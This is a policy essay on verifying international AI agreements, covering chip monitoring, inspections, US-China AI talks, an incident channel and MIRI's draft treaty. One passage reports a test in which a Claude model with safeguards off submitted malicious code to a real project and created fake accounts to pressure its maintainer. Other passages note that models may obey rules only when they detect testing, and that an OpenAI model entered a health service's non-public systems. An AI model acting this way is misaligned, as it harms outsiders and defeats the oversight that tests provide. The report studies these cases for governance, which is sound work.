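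The device is still a specification, but a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make it hard to send a model out of the building unnoticed, as long as guards made sure there was no other cable or radio link, but it would not stop a forbidden training run inside. The secure facility poses a separate problem because AI chips do not always give exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation.

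Inspectors could check a declared training run in a similar way. The developer saves the data, the code and copies of the model at intervals, and a data centre that both sides trust repeats a few segments to see whether it gets the same result. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this data centre would take one to six years to set up. A truthful record of one run does not rule out others, so the operator also has to account for the remaining chip time. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so chips may perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a run that counts as 10²⁵. If inspectors accept repetition as the reason for the extra operations, a dishonest operator could skip it and use the spare time for something else.

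### Asking people

Verification through interviews and whistleblowers needs no new technology. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to know where most of them work. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also promise asylum to informants and their families.

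Interviews could uncover research that satellites would miss. About half of the improvements behind two leading models of 2024 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s, according to research that Scher cites. But a government can keep a secret project small and threaten anyone who talks. AI systems are also taking over more of the research, which leaves fewer people who know enough to report a violation.

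### What a random sample proves

Inspectors can't be everywhere, so they would have to choose which sites to visit. Suppose B declares 100 data centres, of which 10 are breaking the agreement, and inspectors visit 20 at random. The chance that they miss all 10 violators is:

(80 × 79 × … × 71) / (100 × 99 × … × 91) ≈ 0.095

They therefore have about a 90 per cent chance of visiting at least one violator.

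This assumes that the list of sites is complete, that B cannot predict or influence the choice, that B cannot clean up a site before the inspectors arrive, and that the inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, the chance of catching B falls to about 66 per cent. If all the forbidden work takes place at unlisted sites, the chance is zero.

The number of violators matters even more. A government that wants one forbidden model needs only one site, and 20 visits have a 20 per cent chance of including it. If inspectors drew a new sample of 20 every month, their chance of reaching that site would be about 49 per cent after three months and would pass 90 per cent only after 11. Random visits are therefore better at deterring widespread cheating than at catching one secret project. A and B would have to combine them with permanent cameras or with tips about where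 to look.

Sampling works better on records, because a computer can check thousands of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if an operator falsified one record in 1,000, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96 per cent chance of including a false one.

### Two trials at the end of the Cold War

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the US Senate had still not approved the treaty. The Reagan administration claimed that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, and that seismometers could not measure the explosions accurately enough. It wanted to lower a cable into a hole near each large bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet scientists preferred to use seismometers.

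The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet specialists brought their own equipment to Nevada to measure an American nuclear explosion on 17 August 1988, and American specialists did the same in Kazakhstan for a Soviet explosion on 14 September. The experiment also gave seismologists a Soviet explosion of known size for calibrating their distant instruments.

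In June 1990 the two governments signed a new verification protocol. It allowed the cable method for tests planned above 50 kilotons, provided for seismic measurements inside the other country, and let the host use devices to keep the cables from picking up details of the bomb's design. The Senate then approved the treaty, which entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The experiment had helped by giving the negotiators practical experience of how visitors could take measurements at a secret site without learning too much. Other developments also helped. Mikhail Gorbachev had already accepted inspectors at Soviet missile sites in 1987, and both governments had long said that they were keeping to the limit.

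From 1988, more than a dozen governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention sent mock inspectors into chemical plants in their own countries and reported the results to the talks in Geneva. Britain also practised challenge inspections, in which inspectors arrive at short notice at a site that another state suspects, and held some of them at secret military sites. The United States had proposed in 1984 that inspectors be allowed to go almost anywhere, with the host having no right to refuse, but American officials later worried about what foreigners would see.

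The British trials suggested that a host could protect most secrets without turning inspectors away. Their approach became "managed access" in the final convention. The host may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which the inspectors choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is not hiding a violation. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, as Scher notes, so it is still unclear whether managed access would work against a government that was cheating.

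Inspectors checking an AI agreement would need a different version of managed access, because a host that logs off its computers hides what they need to inspect. A and B could test such a version in an ordinary commercial data centre in each country. The host would secretly run a banned kind of job in some weeks, and the visitors would try to identify those weeks. Afterwards the host would list everything confidential that the visitors had learned. The test would give both governments an error rate and a list of leaks, which nobody can work out from a design on paper.

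### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work in their offices. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier company host a permanent team of outside evaluators, and called this the key step towards making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

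Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can remove some information, including customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential material and ask for delays.

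Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent enough. A month before the access began, SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer that a shared fund or governments pay for the evaluation, and that there are no standards yet for this kind of work.

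The arrangement is still useful practice for some of an inspector's job. The evaluators will learn which records they need, how long it takes to understand a company's systems, whether staff talk to them openly, and how much they can publish without revealing secrets. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, so this kind of long-term access can work when the law requires it.

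These evaluations are poor practice for detecting cheating. Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators, who mostly assess whether models and safety practices are dangerous, not whether the company is hiding a training run. Anthropic also treats information about compute and training as commercially sensitive. METR can see such information and publish only its conclusions, but an inspector enforcing a compute cap might have to give the figures to a rival government. To make the exercise more realistic, a few executives could hide a medium-sized training run among the company's ordinary work and see whether the evaluators notice.

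### Treaty-following AI

Some legal scholars hope that AI systems could help governments keep an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. If an official in A told one to book enough chips for a run above the cap, it would refuse. B would then need to know only that A's agents followed the treaty, and wouldn't have to read every instruction A gave them. The scholars think this might make some otherwise impossible agreements acceptable.

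B would still have to confirm that A was using only the compliant agents. A government that wanted to cheat could use a different model, retrain the agent or give the work to people. To rule that out, B would need to know what was running on A's chips, which is the problem the other methods are already trying to solve. The proposal also covers only agents that states deploy, although frontier AI is mostly in private hands.

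The agents might not be reliable either. Users can often trick current models into breaking their rules, and a model that can tell when it is being tested may follow the treaty only then. Scher and Thiergart give a lead time of "1–100? years". They think that today's systems could probably learn to respect an agreement after a few years of research, but that teaching more advanced ones may be extremely difficult.

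An agent would also have to interpret the treaty. If A and B disagreed about whether the cap included the computing used to generate training data, each could give its agents its own reading, and both sets of agents would be following the treaty as they read it. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests special rules of interpretation or a joint tribunal, but the parties would have to negotiate those too. Until someone solves these problems, such agents could help prevent mistakes by officials who mean to comply.

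## Official talks and an incident channel between the United States and China

Any agreement on frontier AI would need officials in Washington and Beijing who are used to discussing the subject with each other. The two governments began such talks in 2024, let them lapse and restarted them in 2026. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither the talks nor the channel limits what either country may build. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures because they are meant to reduce mistrust.

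### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Each government has published its own account of these contacts.

| Occasion | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on guardrails for the most powerful models | A dialogue on AI between the two governments |
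| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on AI, and a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Interest in "minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions | Closer coordination against AI safety risks, and AI always under human control |

The Geneva meeting lasted a day. It produced no joint statement, and the two governments did not announce a second round. Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made their statement on nuclear weapons at a summit in Lima. It is still the most specific thing the two countries have said together about AI.

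The Trump administration started talks again through economic officials. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, and he wanted to write American practices and values into the result and then "roll those out to the world", The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington saw the dialogue as a way to export its own rules.

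Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first session in New York in September. It was part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, alongside talks on tariffs, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry expected the follow-up to use the same trade mechanism. Using the trade channel gives the dialogue two leaders with direct access to their presidents, though neither is a specialist in AI or weapons. It also makes it easier for either side to hold up safety talks because of a dispute over tariffs or chip export controls.

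Xi came to Washington later that week, and the governments announced the dialogue and the channel on 26 September. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action hard.

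### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main sentences and reports that, according to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes the same dialogue and the same purpose, to exchange views on risks and benefits, but calls the subject AI throughout.

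The two texts probably cover the same systems, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, so in a dispute, a government that did not want to report an embarrassing failure could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent. One sentence stating that the two terms mean the same thing would prevent this, but neither government has published one.

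The governments have also described the agenda differently. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary lists neither topic.

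### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" come from Trump's interview with NBC. He thought it would be good to have at least those, but he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add any guardrails. It is hard to call this an agreement, because it does not require either government to do or avoid anything, and the Chinese account does not mention it.

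The next day Bessent described something more specific. In a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he put the agreement in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

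These are different rules. Many warships have defensive guns that can fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version seems to forbid this, while the third would allow it, since shooting down one missile is not a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in 2024. For example, an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

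China has not publicly confirmed any of the three. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi had used nearly the same words about human control in Washington in September. These statements are compatible with Bessent's account but do not mention armed forces. Bessent may well be right about what the presidents said in private, but a negotiator could not rely on his account because China could deny having accepted any particular version.

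Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI at the Shenzhen summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for safety cooperation. Opposing global regulation does not rule out an arrangement between the two countries alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made that distinction in September, when he wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. This is discouraging for other governments, which would have little part in anything the two countries agreed.

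It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Korea Times took the promise to mean the Shenzhen summit itself, and Bessent also expected that meeting to advance the dialogue. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a separate date. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published five days after they met, still described the next round as scheduled for November. The presidents did discuss AI, so both governments could say they had kept their promise. But by early December there was no public sign that officials had met to compare testing methods, the part of the exchange that would help future negotiators most. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

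### How an incident channel works

Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has broken into a Chinese port's computers. The company calls a government office in Washington. A duty officer there decides that the event is serious enough to report and sends Beijing a message that identifies the affected systems and explains that nobody ordered the attack. A duty officer in Beijing confirms receipt, warns the port and asks why the model broke in. If this works, the Chinese government learns of the accident before it starts planning a response to what looks like an American attack.

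For an incident channel to work, the two governments have to agree on five things in advance. A hotline alone is not enough. Washington and Moscow installed one in 1963, a teleprinter link that either government could use or ignore. Until 1971, neither had promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

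| Element | What the governments must decide | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which incidents they must report | "Serious" ones, without a definition |
| Contact point | Which office sends and receives alerts, and at what hours | A direct link between the governments, but no named office |
| Message content | What an alert must contain, and what it may leave out | Nothing |
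| Time limit | How soon the first alert is due | Promptly, without a number of hours |
| Duty to respond | Whether the recipient must acknowledge, answer questions or help | Nothing |

Both governments have confirmed that there will be a channel for AI incidents, but the details are not settled. Most of what else is known comes from American officials. Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. In the talks before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

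The threshold for reporting an incident is the hardest part to write. If it is too high, a government will report only disasters that the other has already noticed, and if it is too low, duty officers will receive so many minor reports that they may miss an important one. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

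The contact point matters because an AI incident can resemble other kinds of incident, leaving it unclear which agency should respond. A runaway model that spreads through a power company's network might fall to a cyber agency, the military or an AI safety institute. The dialogue's two leaders work on trade, and neither runs an office that monitors networks overnight. If the military crisis channel develops separately, the governments will have to decide which channel to use, or send the same message through both.

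Messages sent through the channel could reveal secrets. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder the exchange. A first alert could be short, because the recipient mainly needs to know when the incident began, which systems it may have reached, whether it is still going on and whom to call. The model's name and how it got in could follow later, or not at all.

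The European Union's code of practice gives a rough guide to time limits. Companies that sign it agree to report the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and other kinds of harm within up to 15. Even two days would be slow for a warning meant to prevent retaliation. Because a government can only pass on what it knows, companies would need even shorter deadlines than governments.

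The duty to respond may prove the weakest part of an incident channel. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart over an existing line, and Beijing refused the call. A rule requiring the recipient to at least acknowledge a message within an hour would impose almost no burden, and the sender would learn something if the recipient failed to comply.

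The legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out in Caixin that even a perfect incident channel would only carry news of things that had already gone wrong. He argues that the United States and China should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Would the July 2026 test have to be reported?

A recent case shows how important the trigger is. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

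According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. When the testers later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

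In July there was no channel, so there was no duty to report anything. The following table applies four possible triggers to this case and to one from June, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during the company's own training and testing. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's personal records had been accessed.

| Possible trigger | UK test | Australian health service |
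|---|---|---|
| Serious harm has occurred | No | No |
| The incident threatens the other country's security | Probably not | No |
| The effects could reach the other country | Only if people there use the software | Probably not |
| A model has attacked or entered a real outside system without permission | Yes | Yes |

Under the wording Washington has made public, the UK test would probably not have to be reported, because "serious" normally suggests serious consequences and the test had none. The American proposal about national security threats would also have excluded it, unless the software ran on something important in China. Yet the test is close to the kind of event the channel is supposed to cover. If the maintainer had been a Chinese engineer, they would have seen malicious code and a group of false identities, apparently working together. That looks much more like an intelligence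 operation than a test that went wrong.

There is also some doubt about who would send the alert. As Bessent describes the arrangement, each government reports incidents involving its own models, so the United States would send it. But the test was British, and the British government is not part of the arrangement. The US government would have depended on the British government or Anthropic to tell it what had happened.

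The strongest argument against reporting such cases is that they may be common. Testers switch off safeguards to find out what a model will do, and a government that had to report every bad result might choose not to test. The United States and China could address this with two kinds of notice. They would send an immediate alert about any attack that was still under way or might have reached the other country. Finished incidents in which a model had acted against a real outsider could go into a summary every few months. The UK test would belong in the summary, which would also give the dialogue something concrete to discuss.

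### Quiet talks before the Antarctic Treaty

Cold War rivals made progress on Antarctica by meeting often and saying little in public. In the late 1950s seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims and reserved the right to make their own. Scientists from 12 countries, including these nine, were working there during an international year of research, and several governments feared that a military contest would follow.

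In May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other 11 governments to a conference without fixing a date. Representatives of the 12 countries, mostly diplomats from the embassies in Washington, began preparatory meetings that June. They met in private about 60 times over the next 16 months.

For much of that time the Soviet representative would discuss only procedure, such as when to hold the conference, who should attend and how it should vote. The others circulated draft articles anyway, so the Soviet government could study the proposals and hear the arguments for them without conceding that it was negotiating. Its position softened in the spring of 1959, and when the conference opened in October the delegates had draft articles on most subjects.

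They signed the treaty on 1 December, less than seven weeks later. It bans military activity in Antarctica, lets each party's observers inspect any station at any time, and leaves every territorial claim as it was. The ban on nuclear explosions was harder to agree on. Argentina pressed for it at the conference, and the delegates had to settle it there with much less preparation.

The comparison with AI has limits. No government was earning money from Antarctica or expected to win a war there, so each had little to give up, and the scientists were already cooperating. If the Soviet Union had wanted military bases there, frequent private meetings would not have produced a treaty. The American and Chinese governments, by contrast, both treat AI as central to their economies and armed forces.

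The method is still worth copying for smaller things. So far the AI dialogue has depended on a treasury secretary, a vice-premier and a series of summits, and within two days of the Shenzhen meeting both Trump and Bessent had described it on television. A working group of embassy staff and technical officials could meet every week or two without announcements. It could begin with routine matters such as the layout of an alert, the Chinese and English terms in it, and the duty officers' telephone numbers. If either government was not ready to discuss limits, its representative could decline, as the Soviet one did, and keep attending.

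### Unofficial talks, and whether officials use them

Part of this work has already begun in track-two dialogues. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. Some of the participants, who include retired generals and former diplomats, worked on a glossary of AI terms because they kept finding that the two sides meant different things by the same word. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have focused on risks, as their red lines show.

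In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Canada's Cohere, had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023. The American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings.

Showing that officials have used the results is harder. For years before Biden and Xi made their statement, participants in the unofficial talks had discussed keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions. Some of them had worked for the two governments or still advised them, so the talks probably had some influence. But military officers in both countries had their own reasons to want humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and the presidents might have made the same statement without the talks.

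There are fewer signs of influence since the Trump administration restarted the talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a discussion at Brookings two weeks after the Washington summit, so Chinese state media were at least paying attention. Unofficial groups had spent years trying to give Americans and Chinese a shared vocabulary, but the governments' terminology has diverged. Washington adopted a new name for the whole field, while Beijing has kept the old one in its own announcements.

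## The draft agreements already written for AI

If the United States and China ever moved from exchanging alerts to discussing limits, their diplomats would have several drafts to work from. The most complete, published by Scher and colleagues at MIRI in November 2025, is a treaty text with 15 articles. Three others are less finished: a treaty that restricts a model only if safety tests go badly, a framework convention with a few firm duties, and a set of rules for ending a compute limit.

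Chatham House wants governments to have an off-the-shelf text for a crisis. Its standard for such a text is a fixed core, modular parts that governments can add or drop, and enforcement they could use in practice. Of the four designs, only MIRI's is worded precisely enough for a legal adviser to mark up line by line.

### What the MIRI agreement would ban

Article I commits each party not to develop artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system fits that definition, so under the draft, the parties assume that a developer who breaks the training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. This would cover careless companies, which a test of the developer's purpose would miss.

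The limits work in bands:

- Below 10²² operations, a developer may train a model without telling anyone.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, the developer must first report its code, its data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden. For further training of a model that already exists, the ceiling is 10²³.

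This limit was low even in 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. The agreement would let people keep using those models, since many developers had published the weights and could not recall them. The limit is low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because it has to account for improvements in training methods. As precedents, the commentary cites the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

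To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires owners to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. The number follows from the training limits. At low precision and half their maximum speed, 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 633,000 seconds, or about 7 days

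10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about 2 years

The owner of one small hidden cluster could therefore reach the monitored band in a week, but would need two years to reach the level where the ban applies. Linking several small clusters would be faster, but the draft forbids it.

Governments would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register with serial numbers where available. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Companies would still own their chips and could use them remotely. The commentary cites the START I treaty of 1991, under which Washington and Moscow exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons. It also acknowledges that some chips might not be moved until new buildings are ready, which is hard to reconcile with a 120-day deadline.

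Article VIII restricts research that would get around these limits. It covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in AI chips. A research division would label each topic "controlled", meaning governments monitor the work, or "prohibited", meaning nobody may fund, teach or publish it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The precedents for these restrictions are weaker. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists agreed to hold off on certain genetic experiments, but their rules were voluntary.

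The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is now out of date, since AI systems do a growing share of that research. Using a model for prohibited research would break Article VIII, but to detect this, inspectors would have to know what the model was working on, which is much harder to check than whether a training run is under way. Scher and colleagues warned that waiting would create this problem.

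### Who could block an inspection

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its proposals. In an emergency, the body's director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The commentary presents consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the limits, but it would also prevent one government from tightening an outdated cap on its own.

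The consensus rule also weakens the inspections. The Council can order up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory or a finding that they had broken the agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Under MIRI's draft, the two powers would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical body knew.

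*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a sister version of the November draft, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same training thresholds but a different governing structure. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and can order an inspection by simple majority. If the agency does not respond to a training request within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. The November draft replaced this default approval with the signatures of two inspectors.

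Other countries would probably object most to Article XIV. An amendment takes effect once the Council agrees, so the United States and China could change the duties of France or India without asking them. Scher and colleagues expect governments to bargain over who else sits on the Council, and some would refuse to join without a seat. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA still inspects its nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement for AI.

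### Enforcement and withdrawal

A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then call for sanctions or extra monitoring. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. These actions must be proportionate, end when the threat does, and come with a public statement of purpose. The other parties promise not to retaliate. The article also applies to countries that never signed.

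Most treaties do not state such threats openly. Scher and colleagues prefer to state them, because a clear threat deters better and the text can then set limits on it. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments carry out such attacks, but not that the law permits them. The UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and even states that read this to include an imminent attack would struggle to argue that a training run is one. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a country that has not joined. In practice, it is also hard to imagine the United States bombing a data centre in China, or the reverse.

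A party can leave by giving 12 months' notice and stating that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording common in arms control. During those months it must send its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or permanently disable them. According to the commentary, this goes beyond any earlier withdrawal clause its authors could readily find. A government leaving because it felt threatened would be unlikely to give up its chips first.

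The draft lacks the ordinary clauses on signature, ratification and official languages. Its deadlines run from entry into force, but no article sets out how that happens. Its central promise is also oddly worded, stating that each party "does not develop" superintelligence, where the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies version has "shall not develop". Treaty lawyers use "shall" for binding duties, so the other side could ask whether "does not develop" creates a duty at all. A competent lawyer could fix most of this in an afternoon. Deciding whose ratification the agreement needs would take longer, as the history of the 1996 test ban shows.

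### The staged path

An appendix imagines how the United States and China might work up to all this in six stages.

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI. They promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and research on verification begins.
2. Senior officials get a secure line. Each year the two governments confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the data centres but not the weights, and they warn each other before major training runs.
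3. They negotiate the limits and try out chip monitoring on each other.
4. The agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it, with safeguards.

By December 2026 the two governments had carried out small parts of the first two stages. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons belongs to the first stage, and the incident channel, once it works, would be part of the second. The governments had not made the cyberattack promise or exchanged lists of systems.

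The appendix sets no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next. That is a serious gap, because the same paper warns that chips will spread and monitoring will get harder the longer an agreement takes. Scher and colleagues call the path hypothetical and do not recommend it. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version says the situation is already out of hand and advises against starting with smaller steps. A separate appendix lists work that could begin without a treaty, such as locating the world's AI chips, developing tamper-resistant monitors, and agreeing with China on how to test openly released models for biological risks.

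### A treaty that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would not ban anything in advance. The earlier proposals it reviews would start regulating at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. Under its own treaty, the AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold.

A developer that crosses the threshold must accept audits. Safety institutes or other public bodies test the model periodically during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms can check the company's security and risk management. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government must make sure development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and unlike some rival proposals, it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

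Governments might find this easier to accept than a ban, because companies could keep building larger models as long as they passed the tests. But the approach then depends on the tests, and Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's own view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Their wording also leaves the burden of proof unclear. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next orders a pause only if they determine that it does. Testers would be unable to show either for many frontier models, and a developer's lawyer would then cite the second sentence to oppose a pause that a worried government sought under the first.

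Another question is whose institute decides. Because deep testing exposes secrets, an institute may be able to examine only models built in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's judgement of an American model. China also has no single official institute, although Scholefield and colleagues cite research identifying five organisations that share the work. They do not say what happens when institutes disagree, or what would end a pause.

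### A framework convention with some firm duties

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, worry that AI law will split into rival blocs. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety in a way that protects their lead, while China brings the countries left out into an agreement on sharing AI's benefits. A framework convention could keep both groups in one system, because its opening commitments are vague enough for everyone to sign. It would also leave regulators room to learn, which could help with the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, regulators know too little about a new technology's effects to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change.

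The usual weakness of framework conventions is the delay before later agreements take effect. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The biodiversity convention's first protocol took effect 10 years after the convention did, and another took effect after 21 years. The ozone treaties are the exception, as they took effect within four months of each other.

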